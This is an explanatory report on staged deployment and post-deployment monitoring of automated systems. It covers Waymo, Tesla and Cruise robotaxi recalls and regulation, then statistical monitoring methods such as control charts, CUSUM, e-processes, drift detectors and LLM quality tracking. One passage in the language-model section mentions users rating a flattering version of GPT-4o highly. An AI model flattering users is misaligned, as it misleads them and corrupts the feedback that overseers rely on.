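In May 2026 Waymo's cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The following month the company recalled more than 3,800 cars after at least 13 such incidents, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). A recall of this kind usually means changing the cars' software without bringing them to a garage. Waymo issued an update and paused its freeway service, as Miller (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

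Waymo's cars were back on freeways by the autumn, and the problem returned. Rivers reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, and that the order will stand until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

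Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its cars. It was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

None of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have appeared in crash statistics. The DMV could still act under its definition of an imminent hazard, which requires a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running while officials investigate. The danger to workers on foot in a closed lane fits that definition fairly well.

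A good record in one domain is partial evidence that a driverless car is ready for the next. Many of the skills used on city streets carry over to freeways, where the car still has to track other vehicles, predict what they will do and brake in time. A company with 200 million good miles on city streets therefore deserves more confidence on its first day on a freeway than a company with none. But the old record contains no evidence about situations that occur only in the new domain, and new faults are most likely to appear in those situations.

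An overall crash rate can hide such a fault. Suppose a company's cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on city streets, compared with 3.9 for human drivers. The company then moves 5% of its driving to freeways, where its cars have 4 per million miles and human drivers have 1. Its combined rate is 0.87, compared with 3.76 for people driving the same mixture. The company could truthfully advertise 77% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though its cars have four times as many per mile on freeways.

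A good record in one domain therefore justifies a small start in the next, with results kept separate for each. Waymo started small, limiting freeway rides to employees for nearly two years before opening them to the public, but the fault remained. One possible reason is that closed lanes are rare, so even a long trial may include few of them.

To test a fix for a known fault like this one, the company should count the closed lanes its cars encounter rather than the miles they drive. By the rule of three, it would need 300 encounters without an error to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below 1%. It can stage many of these encounters on a closed course, which is much cheaper than waiting for them in traffic.

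### The school bus recall

Waymo has had similar trouble with school buses, which American drivers generally must not pass while children are getting on or off. In Atlanta and Austin, its cars drove past stopped buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. The company finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the following month.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an inquiry into that fix on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the new software was installed. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software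 Fix* (2026). A larger fleet meets more buses, so the number of incidents can rise while the rate per bus falls. To determine whether the fix lowered that rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the change.

The remaining problems are varied. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision involving a car that had stopped for a police officer's hand signals but started moving again when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars by the time it filed that recall. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California.

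### Tesla's Safety Score

Unlike Waymo, which stages deployment by where its cars may drive, Tesla at first staged it by who could use its software. Full Self-Driving Beta steered, braked and changed lanes on ordinary roads, but the car's owner had to watch and be ready to take over. From October 2021, Tesla admitted owners according to a Safety Score it calculated from their driving.

The calculation started with an estimate of how often the owner would crash. It used the rate of forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and occasions when the car switched off its driver assistance because the owner had ignored warnings. Tesla converted the estimate into a score of up to 100:

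Score = 115.4 − 22.5 × predicted collisions per million miles

Under Tesla's formula, a score of 100 corresponds to about 0.68 predicted collisions per million miles, and a score of 80 to about 1.57. Tesla first released the software to roughly 1,000 owners with perfect scores. It had lowered the minimum score to 80 by September 2022, and in November it dropped the requirement for everyone in North America who had paid for the software. An owner who just qualified in September had a predicted collision rate 2.3 times that of an owner who qualified at the start.

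The Safety Score measured the owner's driving, so it could not show whether the software had improved enough to need less careful supervision. Lowering the required score would be reasonable if it had. Tesla required each owner to reach a specific score but published no condition for widening the release. The careful first users could also make the software look safer than it was, because they were the most likely to catch its mistakes. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the software after NHTSA raised concerns about how it behaved at intersections and responded to speed limits.

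Tesla's robotaxi service has been deployed more like Waymo's. It started in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars and a human observer in the front seat of each, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). Texas, unlike California, did not then require a permit for each stage, so Tesla decided when to move from one stage to the next.

On 3 September 2026 Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside can take over. Tesla told NHTSA that it would gradually add vehicles and locations. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla certified that the Cybercab meets every applicable federal safety standard, and the agency wants to know how far that certification depended on deciding that some standards do not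 apply.

In October NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, three of them from social media, and no crashes. It gives the number of robotaxis as about 1,000. The agency will use the evaluation to decide whether to grant the petition and has not yet found a defect.

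### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Within days one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and the company agreed to halve its fleet at the DMV's request while officials investigated.

On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet.

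The DMV said that Cruise had shown its officials video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate later found that employees had tried to play the full video for regulators, that a poor internet connection had interfered, and that the employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but left in place its permit for testing with a driver, which put the company back at the first stage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

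A numerical limit on serious crashes might well have left Cruise on the road. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about one crash with a serious injury or death every 4.6 million miles. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, so one serious crash was about what human drivers would have had. The DMV acted because of what the car did after the impact and because it believed that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Both reasons were sensible, because a car that cannot detect a person underneath it could repeat the failure, and a regulator that relies on a company's reports cannot supervise the company if they leave out the worst part.

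Acting on judgement also has drawbacks. Cruise could not know beforehand which crash would lead to the loss of its permits, or the public what the DMV would tolerate. The 2026 rules still leave both questions open, though they keep misrepresentation as a ground for immediate suspension. They also allow, but do not require, the DMV to suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. When Waymo recalled its entire fleet in November without a permanent fix for closed lanes, the DMV had already barred its cars from freeways, and they kept carrying passengers on city streets.

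## Setting a performance threshold after deployment

California's officials can stop a driverless fleet without first setting a crash rate that would require it. An operator that wants a fixed limit has to decide seven things in advance. Suppose a hospital uses software to mark urgent letters from family doctors, and the hospital's own doctors check 400 randomly chosen letters a week.

| Part of the threshold | The hospital's choice |
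|---|---|
| Quantity measured | Share of checked letters that the software sorted wrongly |
| Baseline | 5%, from a three-month trial |
| Permitted departure | Up to 8.3% |
| Time window | One week |
| Subgroup | All letters together, and children's letters separately |
| Response | Staff sort letters by hand until engineers find the cause |
| Person obliged to act | The manager on duty for referrals |

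A threshold rule is easy to avoid when part of it is missing. If it sets no time window, a manager can hide one bad month by averaging it with ten good ones. Everyone who sees the alarm can also assume that somebody else is dealing with it, unless the rule names the person responsible.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software now does most of the work of observing systems and detecting problems, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. For medical software, these people could work for the vendor or the hospital. The vendor can compare data from many hospitals, but it has an interest in finding that its own product works well. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022), Feng, Phillips and colleagues expect vendors and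 hospitals to share the work, and want an independent body to run the monitoring itself.

### Absolute limits and comparisons

An absolute limit stays the same regardless of the system's past performance. It is easy to explain, but it misses declines that stop just short of the limit. Comparing each version with the previous one catches such declines, but it can miss small ones that add up. If a hospital allows each new version's error rate to be up to one percentage point higher than the last, five versions that each add half a point will raise the rate from 5% to 7.5% without failing a comparison.

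Human performance matters most in deciding whether to withdraw the system. If the hospital's staff sort 10% of letters wrongly, switching off the software when its error rate is 8.3% will increase errors. But a jump from 5% to 8.3% still suggests that something has broken and may get worse. The hospital could therefore investigate when the error rate rises above the baseline, and withdraw the software when the rate exceeds that of its staff.

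These are examples of a warning limit, which obliges someone to investigate, and an action limit, which obliges someone to intervene.

### Kinds of drift

Drift takes three main forms. In the table, X stands for a model's inputs and Y for the outcome it predicts.

| Kind of drift | What changes | Example | Can the hospital detect it without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The distribution of X | A new practice sends letters full of abbreviations | Yes, by comparing new letters with old ones |
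| Label shift | The distribution of Y | A flu outbreak makes more letters urgent | Partly: the software may mark more letters urgent, but a fault could have the same effect |
| Concept drift | The distribution of Y for a given X | A new guideline makes a familiar symptom urgent | No, because the letters and the software's answers look the same as before |

Detecting concept drift therefore requires correct answers, which engineers call labels. Labels also show whether a covariate shift matters, since the abbreviations might cause errors or have no effect. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), methods that look only for a shift tend to raise false alarms when the shift is harmless.

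The right repair depends on the kind of drift. *WATCH* (2025) tries to identify it with a main monitor and a second one that tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is an extreme covariate shift. If only the main monitor does, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

### Control charts

Even a system that is working properly makes more errors in some weeks than in others. Feng and colleagues call this ordinary variation "common-cause" and an unexpected change in the system "special-cause". A control chart separates them by plotting a measurement over time and drawing a limit beyond the range that ordinary variation usually produces.

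The hospital first works out how much its weekly error rate should vary. If the true rate is p and doctors check n letters, the standard deviation is

σ = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.0109

or about 1.09 percentage points. The usual action limit is three standard deviations above the baseline:

p + 3σ = 0.05 + 0.0327 = 0.0827

The chart therefore signals when doctors find at least 34 errors among 400 letters. A healthy system will reach that number about once every 480 weeks, or nine years.

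Suppose the true error rate rises to 8%. The expected number of errors is then 32, which is below the limit, so the chart signals in only about 38% of weeks. Catching the fault takes 2.6 weeks on average, and there is a 9% chance that five weeks will pass without a signal. A limit of 8.3% therefore gives weak protection against a true rate of 8%.

A limit set at two standard deviations, or 7.2%, would trigger a warning in about 74% of weeks at the higher error rate. It would also trigger one in 3% of normal weeks, which is tolerable if the only response is a closer look.

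These calculations assume the hospital knows its baseline. If it had estimated 5% from a single week of 400 letters but the true rate was always 6%, the chart would raise a false alarm about every 36 weeks instead of every nine years. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such false alarms lead people to make needless adjustments, which can make a process more variable. A longer trial or a somewhat wider limit reduces the risk of false alarms.

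### CUSUM

A control chart of this kind judges each week separately, so three fairly bad weeks in a row count for nothing. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up. It compares two hypotheses, here an error rate of 5% and one of 8%, and gives each checked letter a weight that reflects how much better the second hypothesis explains it. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the weights as

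- for an error: ln(0.08/0.05) = 0.470
- for a correct answer: ln(0.92/0.95) = −0.032

One error therefore cancels out about 15 correct answers. In a week with x errors among 400 letters, the weights add up to 0.502 × (x − 25.6). Rounding 25.6 to 26 gives a rule that a manager can apply with a pencil:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + errors − 26)

The total can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't build up credit that would hide a later fault.

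The hospital also needs a limit for the cumulative sum, S. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) derives one from sequential testing. A tester rejects the first hypothesis once the data are (1 − β)/α times as likely under the second, where α is the chance of a false alarm in a single test and β is the chance of missing a real change. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the ratio is 90. Its natural logarithm is 4.5, and dividing that by 0.502 gives a limit of about nine errors.

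Suppose doctors find 31, 29 and 30 errors in successive weeks. None reaches 34, so the ordinary chart gives no alarm. The CUSUM total goes from 5 to 8 to 12 and passes the limit of 9 in the third week.

If the error rate rises to 8%, this CUSUM takes 2.2 weeks on average to signal, compared with 2.6 for the three-sigma chart. It also raises fewer false alarms, about one every 11 years. (The 1% does not describe its lifetime risk, because the test restarts whenever the total returns to zero.)

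The gain is modest because a rise to 8% is large, and CUSUM helps much more with small, lasting changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average waiting times for a CUSUM that subtracts half a standard deviation each period and signals when the total reaches five standard deviations. The table applies these times to the hospital.

| True error rate | Weeks until the three-sigma chart signals | Weeks until the CUSUM signals |
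|---|---|---|
| 5% (no change) | 370 | 465 |
| 5.5% | 155 | 38 |
| 6.1% | 44 | 10 |
| 7.2% | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 8.3% | 2.0 | 2.6 |

These figures assume normally distributed results and count signals of improvement as well as decline, so they differ slightly from the ones above. This CUSUM is tuned to a rise of one standard deviation, so it is slower than the simple chart to catch a rise of three standard deviations. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), the best amount to subtract each period is half the change the operator wants to catch. An operator worried about both sudden failures and slow decline can run both charts.

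An operator can also make a CUSUM more sensitive after a repair by restarting the total at half the limit instead of zero. For a change of one standard deviation, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 periods to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more common. This is sensible because the repair may not have worked.

In *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, Sibanda and Sibanda (2007) applied a CUSUM to births at Southmead Hospital in Bristol to detect any rise above the 0.44% baseline in the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. They ran the method on old data as if each birth had just happened, and it signalled four times in 2005. By the end of that year there had been 27 such babies, about ten more than expected. The low limits they chose would have produced one or two false signals a year even if nothing had changed, so some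 of the four may have been due to chance. Their procedure allows for this by making a check of the data the first response to a signal.

### Looking repeatedly at the data

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the operator uses it once. If the hospital applied a fresh 5% test every week to a system that was working properly, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

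Repeatedly testing the same data as it accumulates also raises the false-alarm rate, though more slowly because the tests overlap. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), running five tests on up to 200 observations raised the rate from 5% to 16.5%. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) shows a test with a nominal rate of 10% reaching 70% after 500 observations. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), a false alarm is practically certain in most situations if the testing never stops.

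One remedy is to decide beforehand how many times to test the data and when, and to make each test stricter. The US Food and Drug Administration recommends this for clinical trials, according to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), but people who run online products rarely keep to such a schedule.

Another option is a test that stays valid however often people look at the results. The hospital could start with a score of 1. After checking each letter, it would multiply the score by the probability of that result at an 8% error rate divided by its probability at a 5% error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The hospital can therefore check the score daily and raise an alarm at 20 without increasing the chance of a false alarm beyond 5%. Statisticians call this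 kind of score an e-process. In the simulation with five looks, an e-process gave a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

This guarantee slows detection in a system that runs for years. The logarithm of the score falls by about 2.8 in an average healthy week and rises by about 3.2 in an average week at 8%. If the fault began after 50 healthy weeks, the score would take about 44 more weeks to reach 20. A CUSUM avoids this delay by never going below zero, but it will eventually raise false alarms. A lifetime guarantee suits a two-week canary release, but a permanent monitor needs some way to restart.

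Any average taken since launch has a similar weakness. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as an excessive rise in a model's average loss over its whole time in use. If the loss were 5% for 50 weeks and 8% for the next ten, that average would be only 5.5%.

### When correct answers come late

The hospital's doctors supply correct answers within a week, but many operators wait much longer. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which a bank may confirm only when a customer disputes a charge, and loan defaults, which happen months after the lending decision. If labels arrive three months late, even a perfect chart will signal a drop in performance three months after it happens.

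Operators can shorten the wait by measuring an earlier outcome. For software that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, Feng and colleagues suggest also measuring how well it predicts survival for five days. A fall in five-day accuracy only suggests that 30-day accuracy has fallen, but operators can see it 25 days sooner. They can also pay experts to label a small random sample promptly, as the hospital does. This is usually better when experts can judge a case without waiting for the outcome.

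When people act on a prediction, they may prevent the outcome that would have shown it was right. Suppose software correctly warns that 100 patients' blood pressure is about to fall dangerously, and staff prevent the fall in 70 of them. Only 30 of the warnings will appear to have been right. The software will look less accurate the more it helps staff prevent harm, so a threshold on its apparent accuracy could shut down a system that was working well. Feng and colleagues note that withholding warnings for randomly chosen patients would give an unbiased figure but raises an ethical problem. Statistical corrections exist, but they depend on strong assumptions that would have to hold throughout monitoring.

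### How well drift detectors work

Software for detecting drift usually compares recent inputs with a reference set. One common measure in banking, the population stability index (PSI), sorts a variable into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a/e)

where e is the share of reference cases in each bin and a is the share of recent cases. By convention, a value above 0.2 signals an important change.

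In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) tested PSI and four other detectors on census data with 14 variables. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed, and repeated each simulation five times.

| Cases per day | Days out of 30 on which PSI gave a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

With 50 cases in ten bins, each bin should hold about five, so the share of cases in each bin varies a great deal by chance alone. The conventional limit of 0.2 does not account for this. An operator that applies it to samples that are too small for it may get an alarm every day and learn to ignore them all.

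Singh recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It rarely gave false alarms and detected up to 90% of drift days when the drift was large. Another detector, MMD, gave almost as few false alarms but detected almost no drift. Singh also reports that a stricter limit, which corrects for testing many variables, substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list the same number with and without the correction.

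Detectors that track a model's errors need labels, but they measure something closer to what an operator cares about. *What Changed?* (2026) compared several on simulated data. ADWIN, a widely used detector, had a false-alarm rate of 0.18 and missed 60% of changes in one kind of data. DDM, another widely used detector, missed only 5% but had a false-alarm rate of 0.65. Both treat any rise in errors as concept drift, so they identified the kind of drift correctly only half the time. The paper's own detector had no false alarms and no misses in ten runs of each kind of data. Ten runs without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26%, and detectors tend to do well on tests designed by their own developers.

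Researchers also have to decide which alarms to count. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as true if it comes within a set period after the change. It counts further alarms in that period as repeats, not false alarms. Otherwise, a detector that signalled the same change five times would appear to have been wrong four times.

Real data also vary over time in ways that a simple simulation does not. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set detectors' limits using shuffled data, which had no pattern over time. When the detectors ran on the data in their original order, false-alarm rates were between 0.68 and 0.99. Setting the limits on data in the original order removed the falsealarms but left the detectors almost unable to detect a deliberately introduced fault. An operator should therefore set limits using past data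 in the order they arrived, then check that the monitor can still detect a fault introduced on purpose.

Few studies have tested monitoring methods on working systems. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or in controlled conditions, and only nine report tests in live use.

### Monitoring language models

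*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same method to language models. The operator chooses a score, estimates its normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the score departs from that behaviour for long enough. Choosing the score is the difficult part, since most conversations have no single correct answer. Operators often use proxies, such as users' ratings or automatic measures of quality.

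A proxy can hold steady while the performance it represents drops sharply. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT‑4o mini, a small OpenAI model, over conversations of 100 turns. The model's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty. Over the same conversations, two proxies changed little: stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98 and coherence fell from 0.54 to 0.47. None of the paper's early-warning tests worked. User ratings failed in a similar way when people rated the flattering version of GPT‑4o well.

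An operator should check that a proxy changes when quality does before relying on it. It can score a few hundred conversations by hand, including some from a version with a known fault, and see whether the proxy separates good answers from bad ones. It should repeat the check after each major update, because training a model to please users may weaken the link between ratings and quality.

Faults that affect a small share of traffic are hard to detect even with a good metric. According to Anthropic, one of the bugs that worsened Claude's answers in 2025 affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour. Suppose that requests usually fail 5% of the time and affected requests fail 35% of the time. At first, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.24 percentage points, and Anthropic would have to score about 74,000 answers for a three-sigma chart to have an even chance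 of signalling the rise. In the worst hour, about 190 answers would be enough.

Anthropic said that its evaluations had been too noisy and had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. The company promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its production systems. Its internal tests still missed the problems with Claude Code the following spring. InfoQ reports that this was partly because the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

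Customers who build products on a model have a different problem, because the company that runs it may change it without telling them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe a very cheap way to detect such changes. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word), and record the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so they compare averages from two sets of requests and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

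The researchers tested this on 290 altered versions of five small models. They measured accuracy as the chance that an altered model scores higher than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer answers | 0.670 | $146 |

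The method could detect a single step of further training. Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live services every hour for more than four months and found signs of changes at several providers. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities. Where a service returns only text, customers can compare samples of that text over time, as *You've Changed* (2025) proposes.

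Both methods detect change, whether or not it is harmful, so an update that improves a model will set off the alarm just as a fault would. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore for customers to rerun their own quality tests rather than switch the product off.

### Failing subgroups and rare harms

An overall error rate can hide a serious fault that affects few people. Suppose 40 of the hospital's 400 checked letters concern children, and the error rate for those letters rises from 5% to 20%. The overall rate would rise only to 6.5%, and the main chart would take about 15 weeks on average to signal. A separate three-sigma chart for children's letters would signal at seven errors and catch the fault in 1.4 weeks on average.

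Adding charts produces more false alarms. The children's chart gives a false alarm about once in 300 weeks, so ten such charts would give one about every 30 weeks. Small changes are also harder to detect in smaller groups. For medical systems with many monitors, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends methods that control the share of false alarms among all alarms. An operator can also limit the charts to groups for which it has a specific reason to expect trouble, and have doctors check extra letters from those groups.

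For very rare harms, the threshold has to be a single event instead of a rate. If the software makes a fatal mistake in one letter in 100,000, doctors who check 400 letters a week will find one about every five years. The hospital could list events that would require it to suspend the software after one case, and look for them in complaints and patients' records instead of its weekly sample. California's response to the Cruise crash followed similar reasoning, although the state had published no such list.

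A single event is a good trigger if it reveals a fault that could recur, but a poor one if the same thing happens just as often without the software. Operators can also track more common events that tend to come before the harm. The hospital might track urgent letters that the software marked as routine but a receptionist noticed in time.

### Choosing the limit from the costs

The statistical software company SAS describes three ways to set a CUSUM's limits: by the average time until a signal, by the chances of each kind of error, or by cost. Cost is the most useful for an operator, because it forces the question of how bad each mistake would be. For the hospital's simple weekly chart, the average yearly cost is roughly

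52 × a × F + r × M/d

where a is the chance of a false alarm in a healthy week, F is the cost of a needless stop, r is the number of real faults a year, M is the cost of each week that a fault continues, and d is the chance that the chart signals in a faulty week.

Suppose a fault raises the error rate to 8% once every two years. The last two columns give the yearly loss, counting one needless stop as one unit.

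| Errors that trigger a stop | Needless stops a year | Average weeks to catch the fault | Cost if a faulty week costs the same as a needless stop | Cost if a faulty week costs 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7.9 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 18.7 |
| 28 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| 32 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 19.3 |
| 34 (three-sigma) | 0.11 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 26.3 |
| 37 | 0.02 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 49.8 |

If a faulty week and a needless stop cost the same, the best limit is 32 errors, and the three-sigma limit is almost as good. If a faulty week costs 20 times as much, the best limit is 28, and the three-sigma limit costs 74% more. The hospital would then accept two or three needless stops a year to catch faults sooner. Sibanda and Sibanda also prefer a sensitive chart to one with few false alarms for healthcare in general.

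The calculation also shows why a warning limit should be lower than an action limit. Having an engineer read 30 letters is far less disruptive than sending staff back to sorting by hand, so the hospital can tolerate more false warnings. Making the return to hand sorting less disruptive, for instance by keeping staff in practice, lowers the best action limit too.

The hospital will have to guess at some of these costs, and it makes an implicit guess even if it uses the conventional limit of three standard deviations. Under the assumptions in the table, that limit of 34 errors is the best choice only if a needless stop costs between about 2.5 and 5.5 times as much as a week of faulty sorting, which few hospitals would say they believed.

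## Retraining, and the rules for medical AI

Once engineers have confirmed that an alarm reflects a real drop in performance, the operator has to choose a repair. Retraining the model is slow and can introduce new faults, so smaller changes are worth considering first. Much of the evidence on this choice comes from medicine, where hospitals have used risk scores for decades and regulators have written rules for updating them.

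### Repairs short of retraining

Suppose a hospital's software estimates each patient's risk of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, and alerts doctors when the estimate passes 20%. The estimates are well calibrated if about 20% of the patients with an estimate of 20% develop the injury. The estimates can drift too high or too low even if the software ranks patients correctly.

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on the next nine years of admissions. All seven continued to rank patients about as well as before, but all came to overestimate the risk of kidney injury. The error grew over the years in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

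A hospital can correct this by recalibrating, which means adjusting the software's outputs and leaving the model alone. The usual formula works on the logarithm of the odds, where p is the original estimate and p′ the adjusted one:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p/(1 − p))

The hospital estimates a and b from recent patients. Changing a moves every estimate in the same direction, and changing b spreads the estimates out or pulls them together. If kidney injury has become rarer, so that each patient's odds are half what the software predicts, then a should be −0.69 (the logarithm of one half) and b should be 1. An estimate of 50% then becomes 33%, one of 33% becomes 20%, and one of 20% becomes 11%.

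The hospital could instead raise the cut-off for alerts from 20% to 33%. Doctors would get the same alerts as after recalibration, but any percentages shown on their screens would still be wrong. That is acceptable if staff see only the alert, and dangerous if they use the percentage to choose a treatment.

Neither repair changes the order in which the software ranks patients, so if a new drug has begun to damage the kidneys of people who used to be at low risk, the hospital needs to retrain the software. Retraining takes far more data. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the outcome for every number that a simple model estimates. With 50 kidney injuries a month, the hospital could re-estimate *a* within a week or so, but it would need six months of cases to refit a model with 30 variables.

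In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift* (2019), Davis and colleagues introduced a test that picks the simplest adequate repair. In simulations, it generally selected changing only the intercept, *a*, when the outcome had become more or less common, and refitting the model when the link between the inputs and the outcome had changed. The simpler repairs it selected calibrated the model as well as or better than more complex ones. On real hospital data, small samples sometimes led it to select a simpler repair than later results justified.

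### Schedules and triggers

An operator can retrain an AI system on fixed dates or in response to a specific event. In guidance on medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives three examples of what might prompt retraining: a set amount of new data, observed drift, or a set period of time.

Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan for, because the operator knows when it will need test data and staff to check the new version. But faults can start at any time between retrainings. With annual retraining, a fault that starts on a random day waits an average of six months for the next one. If something important changes only once in three years, two out of three retrainings address no important change, though each could still introduce a fault.

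Retraining on a trigger is faster, but it depends on the monitor, and a false alarm leads to needless retraining. Triggered retraining can also come too early. If a hospital retrains on two years of records one month after a sudden change, only about 4% of them come from after it, and the new model will mostly reproduce the old one. The hospital could give recent records more weight, but then it would be relying on a single month of cases.

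A sensible compromise is to schedule the checks and retrain only when they show a need. In the weeks after a sudden change, recalibration or a return to manual work can protect patients while the hospital collects enough new data to retrain.

### When retraining makes matters worse

Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure to judge kidney function, in micromoles per litre instead of milligrams per decilitre. The numbers become 88 times larger and the software's estimates go wrong. Converting the units would fix the problem in an afternoon, but if engineers instead retrain on a mixture of old and new records, the model may learn that creatinine is almost useless for predicting kidney injury.

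The same goes for any cause outside the model. Staff may have started ignoring alerts because there are too many, or a ward may have begun testing only its sickest patients. Engineers should therefore find the cause before they retrain.

A retrained model can also improve overall while getting worse for a small group. If errors fall from 10% to 8% for 95% of patients and rise from 10% to 25% for the remaining 5%, the overall error rate still falls to 8.9%. The operator therefore has to test such groups separately before release, as it does when monitoring them afterwards.

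### Warnings that prevent what they predict

As with the blood-pressure software, doctors who act on a correct warning can make it look false. Retraining on the same records makes the problem worse, because the model learns that the patients it used to flag are fairly safe.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have high levels of lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. Without early treatment, half of those 200 and 5% of the other 800 will deteriorate. The software flags anyone whose estimated risk is above 20%, which means the 200 with high lactate. Doctors treat all the flagged patients and prevent 80% of the deteriorations among them.

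| Period | Patients with high lactate who deteriorate | Other patients who deteriorate | Warnings that look correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode, with nobody acting on the warnings | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 50% |
| In use | 20 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 10% |
| After retraining on records from the period in use | 100 of 200 | 40 of 800 | No warnings |

In use, the software prevents 80 patients from deteriorating, but its measured performance looks very poor. Only one warning in ten seems correct, and the software appears to have caught 20 of 60 deteriorations, compared with 100 of 140 in shadow mode.

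If the hospital retrains the software, the new model learns from these records that high lactate carries a 10% risk. That is below the 20% cut-off, so the model flags nobody, and the 80 deteriorations return. The next retraining, on records from a period without warnings, would raise the estimate back to 50%. The hospital could alternate between good and bad periods without anyone working out why.

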